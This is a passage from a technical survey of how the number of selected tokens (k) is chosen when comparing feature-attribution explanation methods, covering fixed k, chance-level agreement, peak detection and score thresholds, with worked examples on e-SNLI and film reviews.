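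When k is a percentage of the input length, it changes with the length but not with the scores. At 10%, two 200-token reviews each get 20 selected tokens, even if one has a single decisive phrase and the other has evidence spread over many sentences. The choice of percentage can also matter. Without explanations, the student matched the teacher on 92.6% of test reviews. With LIME's explanations, it matched on 93.0% when they contained the top 5% of tokens and 92.0% when they contained the top 40%. These differences are small and may be noise, but someone who tried only one percentage could conclude either that LIME helps or that it hurts. Attention gave the best results at all four percentages tested, so that conclusion did not depend on which of them was used.

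Practice has not changed much since. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five methods by taking the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores from each, to make methods with different mathematical bases comparable. It recommends Jaccard overlap partly because the measure needs no further parameter once the top-k sets are defined, but the result still depends on the choice of 20. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, April 2026) selects 20 square patches from each image and lists the effect of k among the things that need further study.

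Other recent papers report results for several values of k. *PLEX* (2025) compares its own attribution method with LIME at one word, two words, three words and so on. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) uses the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens, and summarises the results with the area under the curve. It does this to test faithfulness, but the same approach would work for agreement.

### Where a fixed cut goes wrong

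A fixed k can select one token and leave out another with almost the same score. In the invented example about the man reading a paper, method B gives "in" a score of .20 and "reading" a score of .18. With k = 4, "in" is the last token selected and "reading" is left out. If B had scored "reading" .03 higher, at .21, the word would have replaced "in", and feature agreement with method A would have risen from .50 to .75, or from moderate to fairly strong agreement.

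A fixed k can also keep selecting tokens after the scores have dropped. For "Great movie for a great nap!", Partition SHAP gave .35 to each "great", .12 to "movie" and .06 to "a". Setting k = 4 highlights "a" alongside the two words that score almost six times as high, but leaves out "for" and the exclamation mark, which score .05. There is an obvious gap in the scores after the second token, but none after the fourth.

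The planted tokens of Bastings and colleagues can be used to estimate how much a wrong k can lower the measured agreement. Suppose that two methods both rank a single planted token first and put the other tokens in random order. With k = 1, they agree completely. With k = 4, each method adds three random tokens. If there are 20 other tokens, about the length of the shorter film reviews in the experiment, the two methods have an average of 3 × 3/20 = .45 added tokens in common. Including the planted token, they share 1.45 of 4 tokens, a feature agreement of .36. In the longer reviews, which have about 200 tokens, it would be .26. The choice of k = 4 therefore makes the methods appear to mostly disagree, even though both correctly rank the planted token first.

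A k that is too small has a similar effect. If two methods both rank a planted pair at the top but in random order, they agree completely at k = 2 but only half the time at k = 1.

Kamp and colleagues (2024) warn that a k that is too high artificially boosts agreement. That usually happens, but here a higher k lowers agreement because the methods agreed perfectly to begin with. Adding random tokens moves agreement towards the level expected by chance, whether it starts above or below that level.

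The chance level depends on the length of the input. Inputs in e-SNLI have between 5 and 113 tokens, so a top-k set with k = 4 covers 80% of the shortest input and less than 4% of the longest.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose that two methods each pick k tokens at random from an input of n tokens. Each of the k tokens in the first set has a probability of k/n of also being in the second. The expected number of shared tokens is the sum of these k probabilities:

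$$E\big[|S_A \cap S_B|\big] = k \cdot \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

Dividing by k gives the expected feature agreement:

$$E[\text{feature agreement}] = \frac{k}{n}$$

If the sets have different sizes $k_A$ and $k_B$, the expected number of shared tokens is $k_A k_B / n$. The table gives the results for k = 4 and three input lengths, including 21, the e-SNLI average.

| Tokens in the input | Expected shared tokens | Expected feature agreement | Probability of sharing at least two tokens | Expected agreement@k |
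|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.00 | .50 | 76% | .68 |
| 21 | .76 | .19 | 15% | .56 |
| 60 | .27 | .07 | 2% | .52 |

When every input uses the same k, the meaning of a feature agreement of .50 depends on the input's length. Two random selections would give .50 on average for an input of eight tokens, but for inputs of 60 tokens they would reach it only about once in 50 inputs.

When k is a percentage of n instead of a fixed number, k/n is the same for every input, apart from rounding. Pruthi and colleagues, who compared methods on film reviews, included random selection among them. Its overlap with every other method was .10, as the formula predicts for the top 10%. LIME's overlap was .11 with both Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT, hardly more than random selection would produce.

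One simple correction is to calculate how far agreement exceeds chance as a share of the most it could exceed it:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{f - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

Here $f$ is feature agreement. The result is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical sets. It equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two annotators, with "selected" and "not selected" as the two labels. The next table applies it to results from three of the studies.

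| Study | Methods | Selected share (k/n) | Feature agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues, payments | SHAP and TreeInterpreter | .05 | .53 | .50 |
| Krishna and colleagues, news | Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input | .25 | .61 | .48 |
| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | Integrated Gradient and layer conductance | .10 | .49 | .43 |
| Jesus and colleagues, payments | LIME and TreeInterpreter | .05 | .24 | .19 |
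| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | LIME and Gradient × Input | .10 | .11 | .01 |

TreeInterpreter explains models made of decision trees, and layer conductance traces Integrated Gradient scores through a layer inside the network. The news result is the highest before correction but slightly lower than the best payments result after correction. The news figure is approximate because it uses the average sentence length, and k/n varies between sentences.

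The formula assumes that all tokens are equally likely to be selected, which is not true of real methods. Across all its explanations for the fraud analysts, LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. If a second method selected the same features most often, the two would overlap far more than k/n without either responding to the particular payment. Similarly, if two methods never selected punctuation or function words in text, the overlap expected by chance at k = 4 in a 21-token sentence with ten other words would be .40 instead of .19. Agreement close to k/n is therefore no evidence that two methods have found the same thing, and even agreement above k/n doesn't prove it.

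### Sentence length bias

Sentence length bias means that agreement between methods tends to rise as k approaches the number of tokens in the input. When k equals that number, agreement is necessarily complete. Kamp and colleagues illustrated the bias in 2023 by plotting agreement among six methods separately for inputs of different lengths.

The bias makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on news than on tabular data such as COMPAS, and suggest that disagreement may increase with the number of features. That may be true, but part of the difference would appear even if every method chose its features at random. COMPAS has only seven features, so with k = 5 any two sets share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below .60. Random selection would give an average agreement of .71 on COMPAS and about .25 on the news sentences.

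Krishna and colleagues also compared COMPAS with a credit dataset of 20 features, using the same percentages of features for both, and found lower rank agreement on the credit data. Equal percentages don't remove the problem for this measure. Two random rankings of n features have the same feature at a given position with probability 1/n, so chance rank agreement is 1/n for any k, which is .14 for COMPAS and .05 for the credit data. Krishna and colleagues partly anticipate this point when they suggest that more features allow more possible rankings and so make a match less likely.

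Length bias could also make a change in the input appear to reduce disagreement. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, explained machine-written summaries of news articles by scoring the articles' sentences, and compared four methods for values of k from 2 to 11. Because the methods often disagreed, Aswani and Shetty divided each article into segments of related sentences, explained each segment separately and averaged the results. At k = 4, feature agreement between attention and Grad-SHAP on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from .33 to .67, and between DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP from .32 to .66. They conclude that segmentation reduces disagreement.

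Shorter inputs alone could produce an increase of this size. If an article of 24 sentences is split into three segments of eight, chance agreement at k = 4 rises from .17 to .50. In a segment of four sentences, the methods cannot disagree about the top four. The other results also fit this explanation. Rank agreement between attention and LIME on BBC articles rose from .09 to .24, but chance rank agreement also rises as inputs get shorter. Spearman's correlation, which has an expected value of zero for random rankings of any length, did not improve. For attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles, it fell from .64 to .43. Segmentation may still have a real benefit, but a fair test would compare the results with random selections from the same segments.

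A similar problem affects the interpretation of agreement curves. *PLEX* reports that its method and LIME chose the same top word for nearly 80% of sentences in an emotion-detection task. Overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose steadily as k grew. The paper calls this rise a "converging consensus" on the broader set of important words. But overlap must reach 100% once k equals the length of the sentence, so it would rise even without any consensus. Agreement on the top word is much better evidence, because chance overlap is lowest when k is 1.

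### Fixed k on e-SNLI

The 2023 experiment by Kamp and colleagues is the most detailed study of how k affects agreement on text. They used e-SNLI, which pairs each first sentence with three second sentences, one for each label. The dataset has 549,361 training, 9,842 development and 9,824 test pairs. For the analysis, they kept development and test pairs that at least three annotators had marked, and their results come from the test pairs.

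Attribution scores can vary between training runs, so the researchers trained DistilBERT ten times with different random seeds. They then chose the model whose attribution scores differed least, on average, from those of the other nine. The average differences ranged only from .00595 to .00628, so the chosen model is hardly more typical than the rest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .89.

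They explained this model's predictions with six methods: Vanilla Gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradient, Integrated Gradient × Input, Partition SHAP and LIME. They calculated agreement@k for each of the 15 pairs of methods at a range of values of k. For two methods, agreement@k runs from .5 to 1.

The pairs of methods fell into three groups. Partition SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially at small k. The nine pairs that included Integrated Gradient or Gradient × Input agreed least. The other five pairs, all drawn from Vanilla Gradient, Integrated Gradient × Input, Partition SHAP and LIME, were in between. Agreement rose with k in the middle and lowest groups.

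Sentence length bias could explain much of that rise. For an input of 21 tokens, random selections would give an agreement@k of .52 at k = 1, .56 at k = 4 and about .66 at k = 10. The high agreement between Partition SHAP and LIME at small k is harder to attribute to chance. Both methods are perturbation-based, which probably explains why they find the same top tokens.

Kamp and colleagues (2024), using the same set-up with k = 4, found a partial explanation for the low group. About 10% of the tokens selected by Integrated Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient × Input were punctuation marks. These three methods also differed from the other three, and from the annotators, in how often they selected stop words and different parts of speech. Pairs in the dataset normally end in a full stop, so the full stop is unlikely to help the model predict the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest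 that these methods may locate the approximate area of an important word instead of the word itself. If so, comparing exact tokens understates how much they agree with the others.

The 2023 experiment's comparison with human annotators gave similar results. Partition SHAP and LIME, which are perturbation-based, agreed with the annotators more than the gradient-based methods did. The gradient-based methods needed a larger k to reach a similar level of agreement. A researcher who tested only a small k would therefore see a bigger advantage for the perturbation-based methods than one who tested a large k.

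Two details of the set-up affect these numbers. Annotators could not mark punctuation, so Kamp and colleagues gave it a human score of zero, which lowers the agreement scores of methods that select it. They also broke ties at random, so once k exceeds the number of words that at least one annotator marked, any further agreement is due to chance.

The results contradict those of Krishna and colleagues, who found that on text, gradient-based methods agreed more with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs. Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input, which had a feature agreement of .61 on news, are in the group that agrees least on e-SNLI.

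The choice of k alone probably doesn't explain the contradiction, since .61 is well above the .25 expected by chance. The studies also differ in the task (news topics versus sentence pairs), the model (an LSTM, an older type of network, versus DistilBERT) and the version of SHAP. Selecting features by magnitude, as Krishna and colleagues do, rather than by value could also matter a lot for this pair, because Gradient × Input scores can be negative.

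For example, with k = 4, Vanilla Gradient selects "nap", "movie" and both occurrences of "great" in "Great movie for a great nap!". If Gradient × Input selects by magnitude, it shares three of these four tokens. If it selects by value, it shares only two, because it leaves out "movie" and the first "great", which have negative scores.

The results of Krishna and colleagues also vary between datasets. On COMPAS, Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input consistently showed strong disagreement. LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of .95 on images divided into regions, while the rankings of individual pixels by Integrated Gradient and SmoothGrad were uncorrelated. The pixel and region results are not directly comparable, but the pixel results give little support to a general rule that gradient-based methods agree with each other. Kamp and colleagues advise caution about generalising across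 models, datasets and tasks, and their own results come from a single model and dataset.

### Reasons to keep k fixed

Despite these problems, a fixed k is useful because it is easy to state and reproduce, and it requires no decisions about what counts as a meaningful score or a gap between scores. Readers can also calculate the overlap expected by chance from k and the input lengths, which is harder when k varies by method and input.

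Equal set sizes also make some experiments fairer. In the student and teacher experiment, a method that selected 40 tokens would give the student more information than one that selected five, so a better result might reflect the amount of information rather than its quality. Similarly, Jesus and colleagues showed their fraud analysts explanations from all three methods in the same format, because analysts who could tell the methods apart by appearance might have judged them on that. If one method had shown three features and another ten, the analysts could have told them apart.

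People also have limited time and attention. The data scientists in the interviews usually looked at five to ten features, and Kamp and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a low k makes explanations easier to digest. Ten per cent of a 500-word passage would be 50 words, which is too many to take in at a glance. A maximum k would solve this problem just as well as a fixed k, since an explanation with two important words does not need to be padded to six.

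There is less evidence about how many features suit users. In the fraud experiment, analysts took an average of 43 to 50 seconds per payment when they saw the model's risk score and six features, compared with 60 seconds with only the payment data. They took 45 seconds with the risk score but no explanation, so the six features do not seem to have saved time. Accuracy was 57% to 60% with explanations and 62% with the data alone. The experiment did not vary the number of features, so it can't show whether three or ten would have worked better.

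A fixed k is clearly right when every input has the same known number of important tokens, as in the experiment with planted words. For that experiment, Bastings and colleagues also offer a measure that doesn't use k, the average depth in the ranking at which all the planted tokens have appeared. They note that their precision measure would also work with a k that varies between inputs, which natural shortcuts would often need. For example, film-review classifiers have learned to rely on ratings written in the text, and "3 out of 10" has four tokens while "7 / 10" has three.

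## Choosing k by detecting peaks in the scores

The scores in an attribution profile rise and fall from token to token across a sentence. Kamp and colleagues (2023) count the tokens where the scores peak above the profile's average and use that count as k. This gives each method its own k for each sentence, without anyone having to choose k in advance or collect human annotations.

The idea comes from event detection in time series, which means finding when something happened in a series of measurements. Biologists, for example, take a spike in the hormone cortisol as a sign of stress. According to *Time Series Analysis for Physiological and Endocrinological Data*, a common way to find spikes is to keep every measurement that is higher than its neighbors. Some of these points will be noise, so the user also needs a carefully chosen threshold or some other test.

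Kamp and colleagues cite a peak detector that Palshikar published in 2009. As *A Sequential Algorithm for Signal Segmentation* describes it, the detector first scores how far each point stands out within a window of nearby points. It then compares the peaks with their average and applies a threshold measured in standard deviations. The documentation of scorepeak, a software package for the R language, gives one version of the local score:

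$$S_1(i) = \frac{\max_{j \in L}(x_i - x_j) + \max_{j \in R}(x_i - x_j)}{2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the measurement at point $i$, and $L$ and $R$ are the points to its left and right within the window. The user has to choose the width of the window, the number of standard deviations and the type of local score. Kamp and colleagues fixed all three, using a window of one token on each side, the mean of the profile as the threshold, and a yes-or-no local test.

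### The selection rule

Let $a_1$ to $a_n$ be the scores of a sentence's tokens in reading order, and $\bar a$ their mean. The rule selects the tokens

$$P = \{\, i : a_i > a_{i-1},\ a_i > a_{i+1},\ a_i > \bar a \,\}, \qquad k = |P|$$

In pseudocode:

```
input: scores a[1], ..., a[n] in reading order
mean = (a[1] + ... + a[n]) / n
selected = empty set
for i from 2 to n - 1:
    if a[i] > a[i-1] and a[i] > a[i+1] and a[i] > mean:
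        add token i to selected
k = number of tokens in selected
return selected, k
```

In their 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues call the comparison with the neighbours *local importance* and the comparison with the mean *global importance*. The local condition keeps only the highest-scoring token in a run of high scores, so the run counts as one signal. They argue that without this condition, groups of redundant neighbours would raise k and inflate agreement. The global condition removes small peaks among low scores.

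The rule selects the peaks themselves, which may not be the k highest-scoring tokens. In one example from Kamp and colleagues, the peaks in a Vanilla Gradient profile were "reading", "paper" and "argue", which were also the three highest-scoring tokens. In another, the rule found two peaks in an Integrated Gradient profile that were left out at fixed k values of 3, 5 and 7. Their scores were higher than those of the surrounding words but too low overall to be included at those values.

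### Edges, ties and pieces of words

The first and last tokens have only one neighbour each. The pseudocode skips them because the published definition requires two, but the 2023 paper doesn't discuss them. Skipping them can change k. Partition SHAP's scores for "Great movie for a great nap!" have a mean of .14, and both occurrences of "great" have the highest score, .35. If the first token cannot be a peak, the rule selects only the second "great". The scorepeak package can instead mirror the series at its ends or join the ends in a circle. Either option would select both occurrences, so k would be 2 instead of 1.

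High scores on the first token can also be systematic. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of full stops and commas with random labels, so that no position carried any information. On one of these models, ModernBERT, Vanilla Gradient still strongly favoured the first position. A rule that skips the first token would hide this bias from anyone who looked only at the selected tokens.

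DistilBERT's input also contains special markers, including one that separates the two sentences of an e-SNLI pair. If the markers stay in the profile, the first word has a left neighbour and can become a peak, but a marker with a high score could prevent this or become a peak itself. Removing the separator makes the first sentence's final full stop a neighbour of the second sentence's first word. In their 2023 paper, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens don't say whether they kept or removed the markers. In the 2025 experiments, Kamp, Bakker and Blok removed the markers at the start and end after calculating the scores.

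The definition also does not allow for ties. A peak must be strictly higher than both neighbours, so neither of two adjacent tokens with the same score can be a peak. Suppose method A in the invented example had given .60 to both "reading" and the second "a". Neither would be a peak, "paper" would still be lower than its neighbour, and "suit" would fall below the new mean of .23. The rule would select only "man", which would have the fourth-highest score.

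Tokenisers also split some words. Kamp and colleagues show a sentence in which "unloading" becomes "un" and "loading", each with its own score. The two pieces are neighbours, so the rule can select at most one of them, and two methods that select different pieces count as disagreeing about the word. Adding the pieces' scores together first would avoid this, but it would also change the mean and the number of tokens. Anyone reproducing a dynamic k therefore needs to know how the original researchers handled edges, markers, ties and split words.

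### Peaks in the invented example

The rule gives these results for "The man in a suit is reading a paper."

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | .21 | .15 |
| Peaks above the mean | man (.30), suit (.22), reading (.60), paper (.45) | man (.28), suit (.25), second "a" (.24) |
| Dynamic k | 4 | 3 |

The sets share two of five distinct tokens, so agreement@k is .70, compared with .67 at a fixed k of 4. The methods share two tokens in both cases, but agreement rises because B no longer selects "in", which A never selected.

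Both rules give a k of 4 for A, but they select different tokens. The second "a" has A's third-highest score, .40, but it stands between "reading" and "paper", which both score higher, so peak detection drops it and adds "suit", which scores .22. A's highlighted words are then "man", "suit", "reading" and "paper", which most people would find a better summary of the sentence. This is partly luck, since peak detection doesn't exclude articles, and B still selects the second "a".

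A researcher could instead use the number of peaks as k and take the k highest scores. Agreement@k would again be .70, but the two shared tokens would be "man" and the second "a". Readers can't tell from the agreement score alone which procedure the researcher used.

Peak detection is also sensitive to small differences in scores. "Suit" exceeds A's mean by only .01. If A had scored it .20, the rule would have dropped it, and agreement@k would have fallen from .70 to .60. Such jumps occur with peak detection when a score is close to the mean or to a neighbour's score, and with a fixed k when scores nearly tie around the last selected place.

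### How many peaks real profiles have

On e-SNLI, Kamp and colleagues found an average k of 4.5 for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradient. Their 2024 paper gives this average for all six methods. It also gives the number of peaks when the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean, which is so low that it removes almost none of them.

| Method | Peaks with almost no threshold | Peaks above the mean |
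|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 7.4 ± 1.9 | 4.5 ± 1.7 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 7.6 ± 2.7 | 4.6 ± 1.7 |
| LIME | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 8.1 ± 2.8 | 5.7 ± 2.4 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.3 ± 2.8 | 6.8 ± 2.6 |
| Integrated Gradient | 8.5 ± 2.9 | 7.3 ± 2.6 |

Kamp and colleagues describe the 2023 values as close to the human average of 4 ± 3. This description fits Partition SHAP, but Integrated Gradient selects almost twice as many tokens as the average annotator.

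The first column is close to what scores in random order would produce. In a random order, each of three adjacent scores is equally likely to be the highest, so a token with two neighbours is a local maximum one time in three. A sentence of $n$ tokens would therefore have $(n-2)/3$ local maxima on average. The average sentence in the 2024 paper has 24.4 tokens, which gives about 7.5 local maxima. The number of local maxima therefore reflects sentence length more than how many separate things mattered to the model.

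The differences between methods come mostly from the comparison with the mean. If a share $q$ of the tokens score above the mean and the order is random, the probability that a token with two neighbours passes both tests is

$$\frac{1 - (1-q)^3}{3}$$

If half of the tokens score above the mean, the expected k for 24.4 tokens is 6.5, near the values for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient. If a quarter do, the expected k is 4.3, near the values for Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient. A profile with a few very high scores should therefore give a low k, because those scores raise the mean above most of the others. Selecting fewer tokens for such a profile is sensible, but the reason has little to do with peaks.

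Kamp and colleagues argue that dynamic k can account for sentence length bias because it estimates k separately for each input. The calculation suggests that it might help simply because the expected number of peaks grows almost in proportion to sentence length, much as k would if it were set to a percentage of the tokens.

### Changes in agreement on e-SNLI

Kamp and colleagues compared agreement under dynamic k with agreement at several fixed values. Dynamic k mainly increased agreement for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient, which had agreed least with the other methods. The table shows how much higher agreement@k was with dynamic k.

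| Compared with fixed k of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | +.10 | +.08 | +.05 | +.02 | +.01 |
| Integrated Gradient | +.01 | +.04 | +.02 | +.01 | +.00 |

Dynamic k did not improve agreement over fixed values of k above 5. At a fixed k of 4, the value based on human annotations, the gains were tiny, and Kamp and colleagues called them marginal in 2024. The larger gains come from comparing about seven dynamically selected tokens with a fixed one, two or three, and agreement for these methods rises with k anyway. A fixed k of 7 would be a fairer comparison for Integrated Gradient, and dynamic k has no advantage there. Testing whether the remaining gains exceed chance would require a random baseline.

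Kamp and colleagues conclude that dynamic k "consolidates the disagreement" between methods. In their abstract, they go further and write that the advantage of the perturbation-based methods and Vanilla Gradient disappears. Their 2024 results with the same rule don't support that stronger claim. Partition SHAP and LIME had an agreement@k of .78, while Integrated Gradient reached at most .59 with any other method and Gradient × Input at most .60. The corresponding Jaccard overlap is .56 for Partition SHAP and LIME, and at most about .20 for the other two methods.

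The other main conclusion is that dynamic k can replace human annotations for choosing k. It produced about the same agreement with human rationales as a fixed k of 4, without using the annotations. This would be useful because token-level annotations are expensive. Marking the words in e-SNLI, for example, took 6,325 annotators.

They also point out that the gains over fixed k disappear just above the human average, and suggest that dynamic k may therefore estimate that average. This second argument is weak because agreement between these methods rises as the fixed k increases, so at some value it must reach the agreement under dynamic k, regardless of how many words the annotators marked. That value happened to be about 5 here, on a dataset where people mark four words on average. A better test would use datasets whose annotators typically mark one word or 15, to see whether dynamic k changes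 with the number marked.

### Two important words in a row

The rule can never select two adjacent tokens, but sometimes this does no harm. In a film rating such as "7 / 10", the numbers are the informative tokens, and both can be peaks because the slash separates them. For a long noun phrase such as "a man in a suit", a user may need only one or two words to see which part of the sentence mattered.

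It does more harm when the meaning depends on two words together. Suppose a classifier labels "The film is not good." as negative, and two methods give these invented scores:

| Token | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| The | .01 | .01 |
| film | .10 | .10 |
| is | .05 | .05 |
| not | .40 | .45 |
| good | .45 | .40 |
| full stop | .02 | .02 |

With a fixed k of 2, both methods select "not" and "good", so agreement@k is 1. With peak detection, the first method selects only "good" and the second only "not", and agreement@k falls to its minimum of .50. The methods' scores differ by just .05 on each word, yet the methods now appear to have nothing in common. The explanations are also harder to understand, since a user of the first method would see "good" highlighted as the reason for a negative label.

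Attribution methods can favour different words in the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues (2024) looked at noun phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Vanilla Gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of 1,963 cases, and in about half of these, Gradient × Input selected the determiner. Kamp and colleagues used a fixed k of 4, which leaves room for both words, but with peak detection a method can select only one of the two.

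Peak detection also spreads the selected tokens across the sentence. With a fixed k of 4, Integrated Gradient selected tokens from an average of 3.7 phrases per input. With dynamic k, it selected an average of 7.3 tokens from 6.9 phrases, so nearly every token was in a different phrase. Kamp and colleagues see this as an advantage when several parts of the input should matter, as they assume is true of sentence pairs. They also acknowledge that people tend to group words into phrases, which isolated key tokens may not capture, and in 2023 they proposed that future work use linguistic information to highlight whole phrases.

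### Word order and window width

The selected tokens depend on word order even when the model's predictions do not. For example, a classifier that ignores order might always give "great" a score of .50, "fun" .40 and "and" .02. If the other words in a review score close to zero, "great fun" contains one peak and "great and fun" contains two. Adding "and" doubles the number of selected tokens, although it contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

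The order of the columns in a table is usually arbitrary. The features in COMPAS, such as age and number of prior offences, have no natural order. Suppose that five features have scores of .05, .40, .30, .02 and .01, in column order. Only the second is a peak. If someone swaps the third and fourth columns, there are two peaks, although the model, the person and each feature's score are the same. Kamp and colleagues write that dynamic k works for any attribution profile, but the method makes sense only if the order of the features means something.

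Window width also affects the result. *Time Series Classification for Predicting Biped Robot Step Viability*, which analyses sensor data from a walking robot, counts a point as a peak only if it is higher than two neighbours on each side. Kamp and colleagues used a window of one token in both papers and left windows of two and three to future work. The next table shows the effect of window width on the invented example, assuming that tokens near the ends of the sentence are compared only with the neighbours they have.

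| Neighbours on each side | Peaks of A | Peaks of B | Agreement@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man, suit, reading, paper | man, suit, second "a" | .70 |
| 2 | man, reading | man, suit, second "a" | .63 |
| 3 | man, reading | man | .75 |

Agreement falls and then rises as the window widens, so a researcher who wanted a particular result could probably find a window that gave it. Wider windows also change k predictably. With a window of two, a peak must be the highest of five tokens. In a random order, this happens one time in five, which gives about four peaks in a sentence of 24.4 tokens. A window of two would therefore bring k close to the human average on e-SNLI even if the order of the scores carried no information.

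Work on signal segmentation suggests that such settings matter outside toy examples. *A Sequential Algorithm for Signal Segmentation* compares Palshikar's detector with a new method that divides a recording wherever its power changes, and finds the detector much more sensitive to its settings. On 15 minutes of underwater sound containing only background noise, the detector reported many events at both thresholds tested. The task suits the new method better, since a change in power is not quite the same as a peak. Still, the researchers could tell that the events were false by listening to the recording, whereas attribution profiles have no equivalent check.

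### Later use

In the most direct follow-up, a 2024 paper, the same three researchers kept the neighbour condition and tested other thresholds. Both papers use DistilBERT and e-SNLI, so they provide little evidence about how the rule works on other models or tasks. Kamp and colleagues report that attributions took much longer to compute for RoBERTa, a larger model, and that its tokens were harder to align with the words people had annotated.

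Peak detection has not become the standard way to choose k, even in its first author's work. Kamp, Bakker and Blok used a fixed k of 1 in 2025 because they expected a single word to signal the label in one of their tasks. Kamp's doctoral thesis from September 2026, *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models*, treats the choice of explanation tokens as one of several decisions that affect how far people can rely on attribution methods.

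Research on larger language models still uses fixed values of k. *DMDIntel* (2026) explains classifications by Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with three to seven billion parameters, and compares the top 10 or top 20 tokens with human annotations. In two of its three datasets, very few inputs have more than ten annotated tokens, so the top 20 almost always include tokens that nobody marked. Choosing k separately for each input could help with these datasets.

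Peak finding works on the scores of large models, at least for other purposes. *PISanitizer* (2025), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in long texts, smooths a model's attention weights, finds the peaks, groups those that are close together and treats the surrounding tokens as one passage. The same grouping would let an explanation highlight "not good" as a unit, but someone would have to choose how much to smooth the scores and how close peaks must be to be grouped.

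## Choosing k with a threshold on the scores

A threshold rule selects every token whose score is high enough, wherever the token stands in the sentence. For a minimum score $t$, it selects

$$S = \{\, i : a_i > t \,\}, \qquad k = |S|$$

Unlike the peak rule, a threshold can select two important words in a row. In the invented profiles for "The film is not good.", the mean score is .17 for both methods. With the mean as the threshold, both select "not" and "good" and so agree completely. A threshold also works for tables because it does not depend on column order, but choosing its value $t$ is hard.

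### A fixed minimum score

The simplest choice is to use one value of $t$, such as .1, for every input. Kamp and colleagues (2023) attribute this rule to *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019), but that paper applies its cut-off to the model's predictions, not to attribution scores.

Camburu and colleagues studied a network that selects some of the words in a beer review and predicts a rating from those words alone. They removed the selected words one at a time and called a word "clearly relevant" if removing it changed the predicted rating by at least .1, which is one step on the 0-to-1 rating scale.

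Camburu and colleagues wanted words that the network had certainly used, so that they could check whether LIME, SHAP and L2X ranked words the network had ignored above them. A strict cut-off suits that purpose, but it would be a poor way to choose k because it leaves so few words. Among the reviews that had passed an earlier filter, between 58% and 73% had no clearly relevant word, depending on whether the rating was for appearance, aroma or palate, and the rest usually had one or two. L2X needs to know the number of important words in advance, so Camburu and colleagues gave it the average number that people had highlighted, which was 23, 18 or 13 for the three ratings, far more than the cut-off usually left.

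One problem with applying a threshold of .1 to attribution scores is that the methods use different scales. For "Great movie for a great nap!", four tokens score above .1 with Vanilla Gradient, three with Partition SHAP, one each with LIME and Gradient × Input, and none with either version of Integrated Gradient.

The other problem, as Kamp and colleagues point out, is that absolute scores tend to get smaller in longer sentences. For methods whose scores add up to a fixed total, the average score falls as the input gets longer. If the total is .9, the average is .09 for ten tokens, .04 for 21 tokens and .008 for 113 tokens, the longest input in e-SNLI. If none of the scores is negative, at most eight tokens can exceed .1, however long the input is.

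### The mean and the standard deviation

A threshold calculated from the profile itself avoids the problem of scale. The most common form is

$$t = \mu + c\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $c$ is usually 0, 1 or 2. Multiplying all the scores by ten, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which tokens are selected.

Setting $c = 0$ amounts to treating every above-average score as important. If the scores differ at all, even only by noise, the rule selects at least one token. It is also sensitive to padding. Adding 90 tokens with a score of zero to method A's profile in the invented example would lower its mean from .21 to .021. The rule would then select eight of the original ten tokens instead of five, although none of their scores had changed.

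A larger $c$ makes the rule much stricter. For any set of scores, at most half of the tokens can score one or more standard deviations above the mean, and at most a fifth can score two or more. The highest score in an input of $n$ tokens can be at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, so no token in a five-token input, the shortest in e-SNLI, can score more than two above it, even if one word entirely decides the prediction.

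Even the formula for the standard deviation can affect the result. In the invented example, B has a mean of .15. Dividing by $n$ gives a standard deviation of .087 and a threshold of .237, so the second "a", with a score of .24, is above the threshold. Dividing by $n - 1$, as many statistics packages do, gives a threshold of .241, so the second "a" is below it.

Researchers use this type of threshold to explain generated text. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe, which first compares the model's predictions with and without earlier sentences to find which words in a translation depend on those sentences. It then attributes each of these words to particular words in the context. Each step produces a list of scores that needs a cut-off.

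Sarti and colleagues selected tokens with scores at least one standard deviation above the mean of each example when they compared PECoRe's results with human annotations. They call this rule naive. When they looked for interesting cases in unannotated text, they used two standard deviations to keep only very salient tokens. In one case, the model translated the sports result "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. A strict threshold makes sense for this kind of search because it doesn't matter if most sentences produce nothing.

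The PECoRe command in Inseq, a software library for explaining text generation, also uses one standard deviation as its default threshold for selecting output tokens. The code of a PECoRe demonstration on Hugging Face has settings for both a standard-deviation threshold and a top-k limit for filtering context tokens. Combining them is sensible because the threshold removes tokens with low scores and the limit keeps the explanation short.

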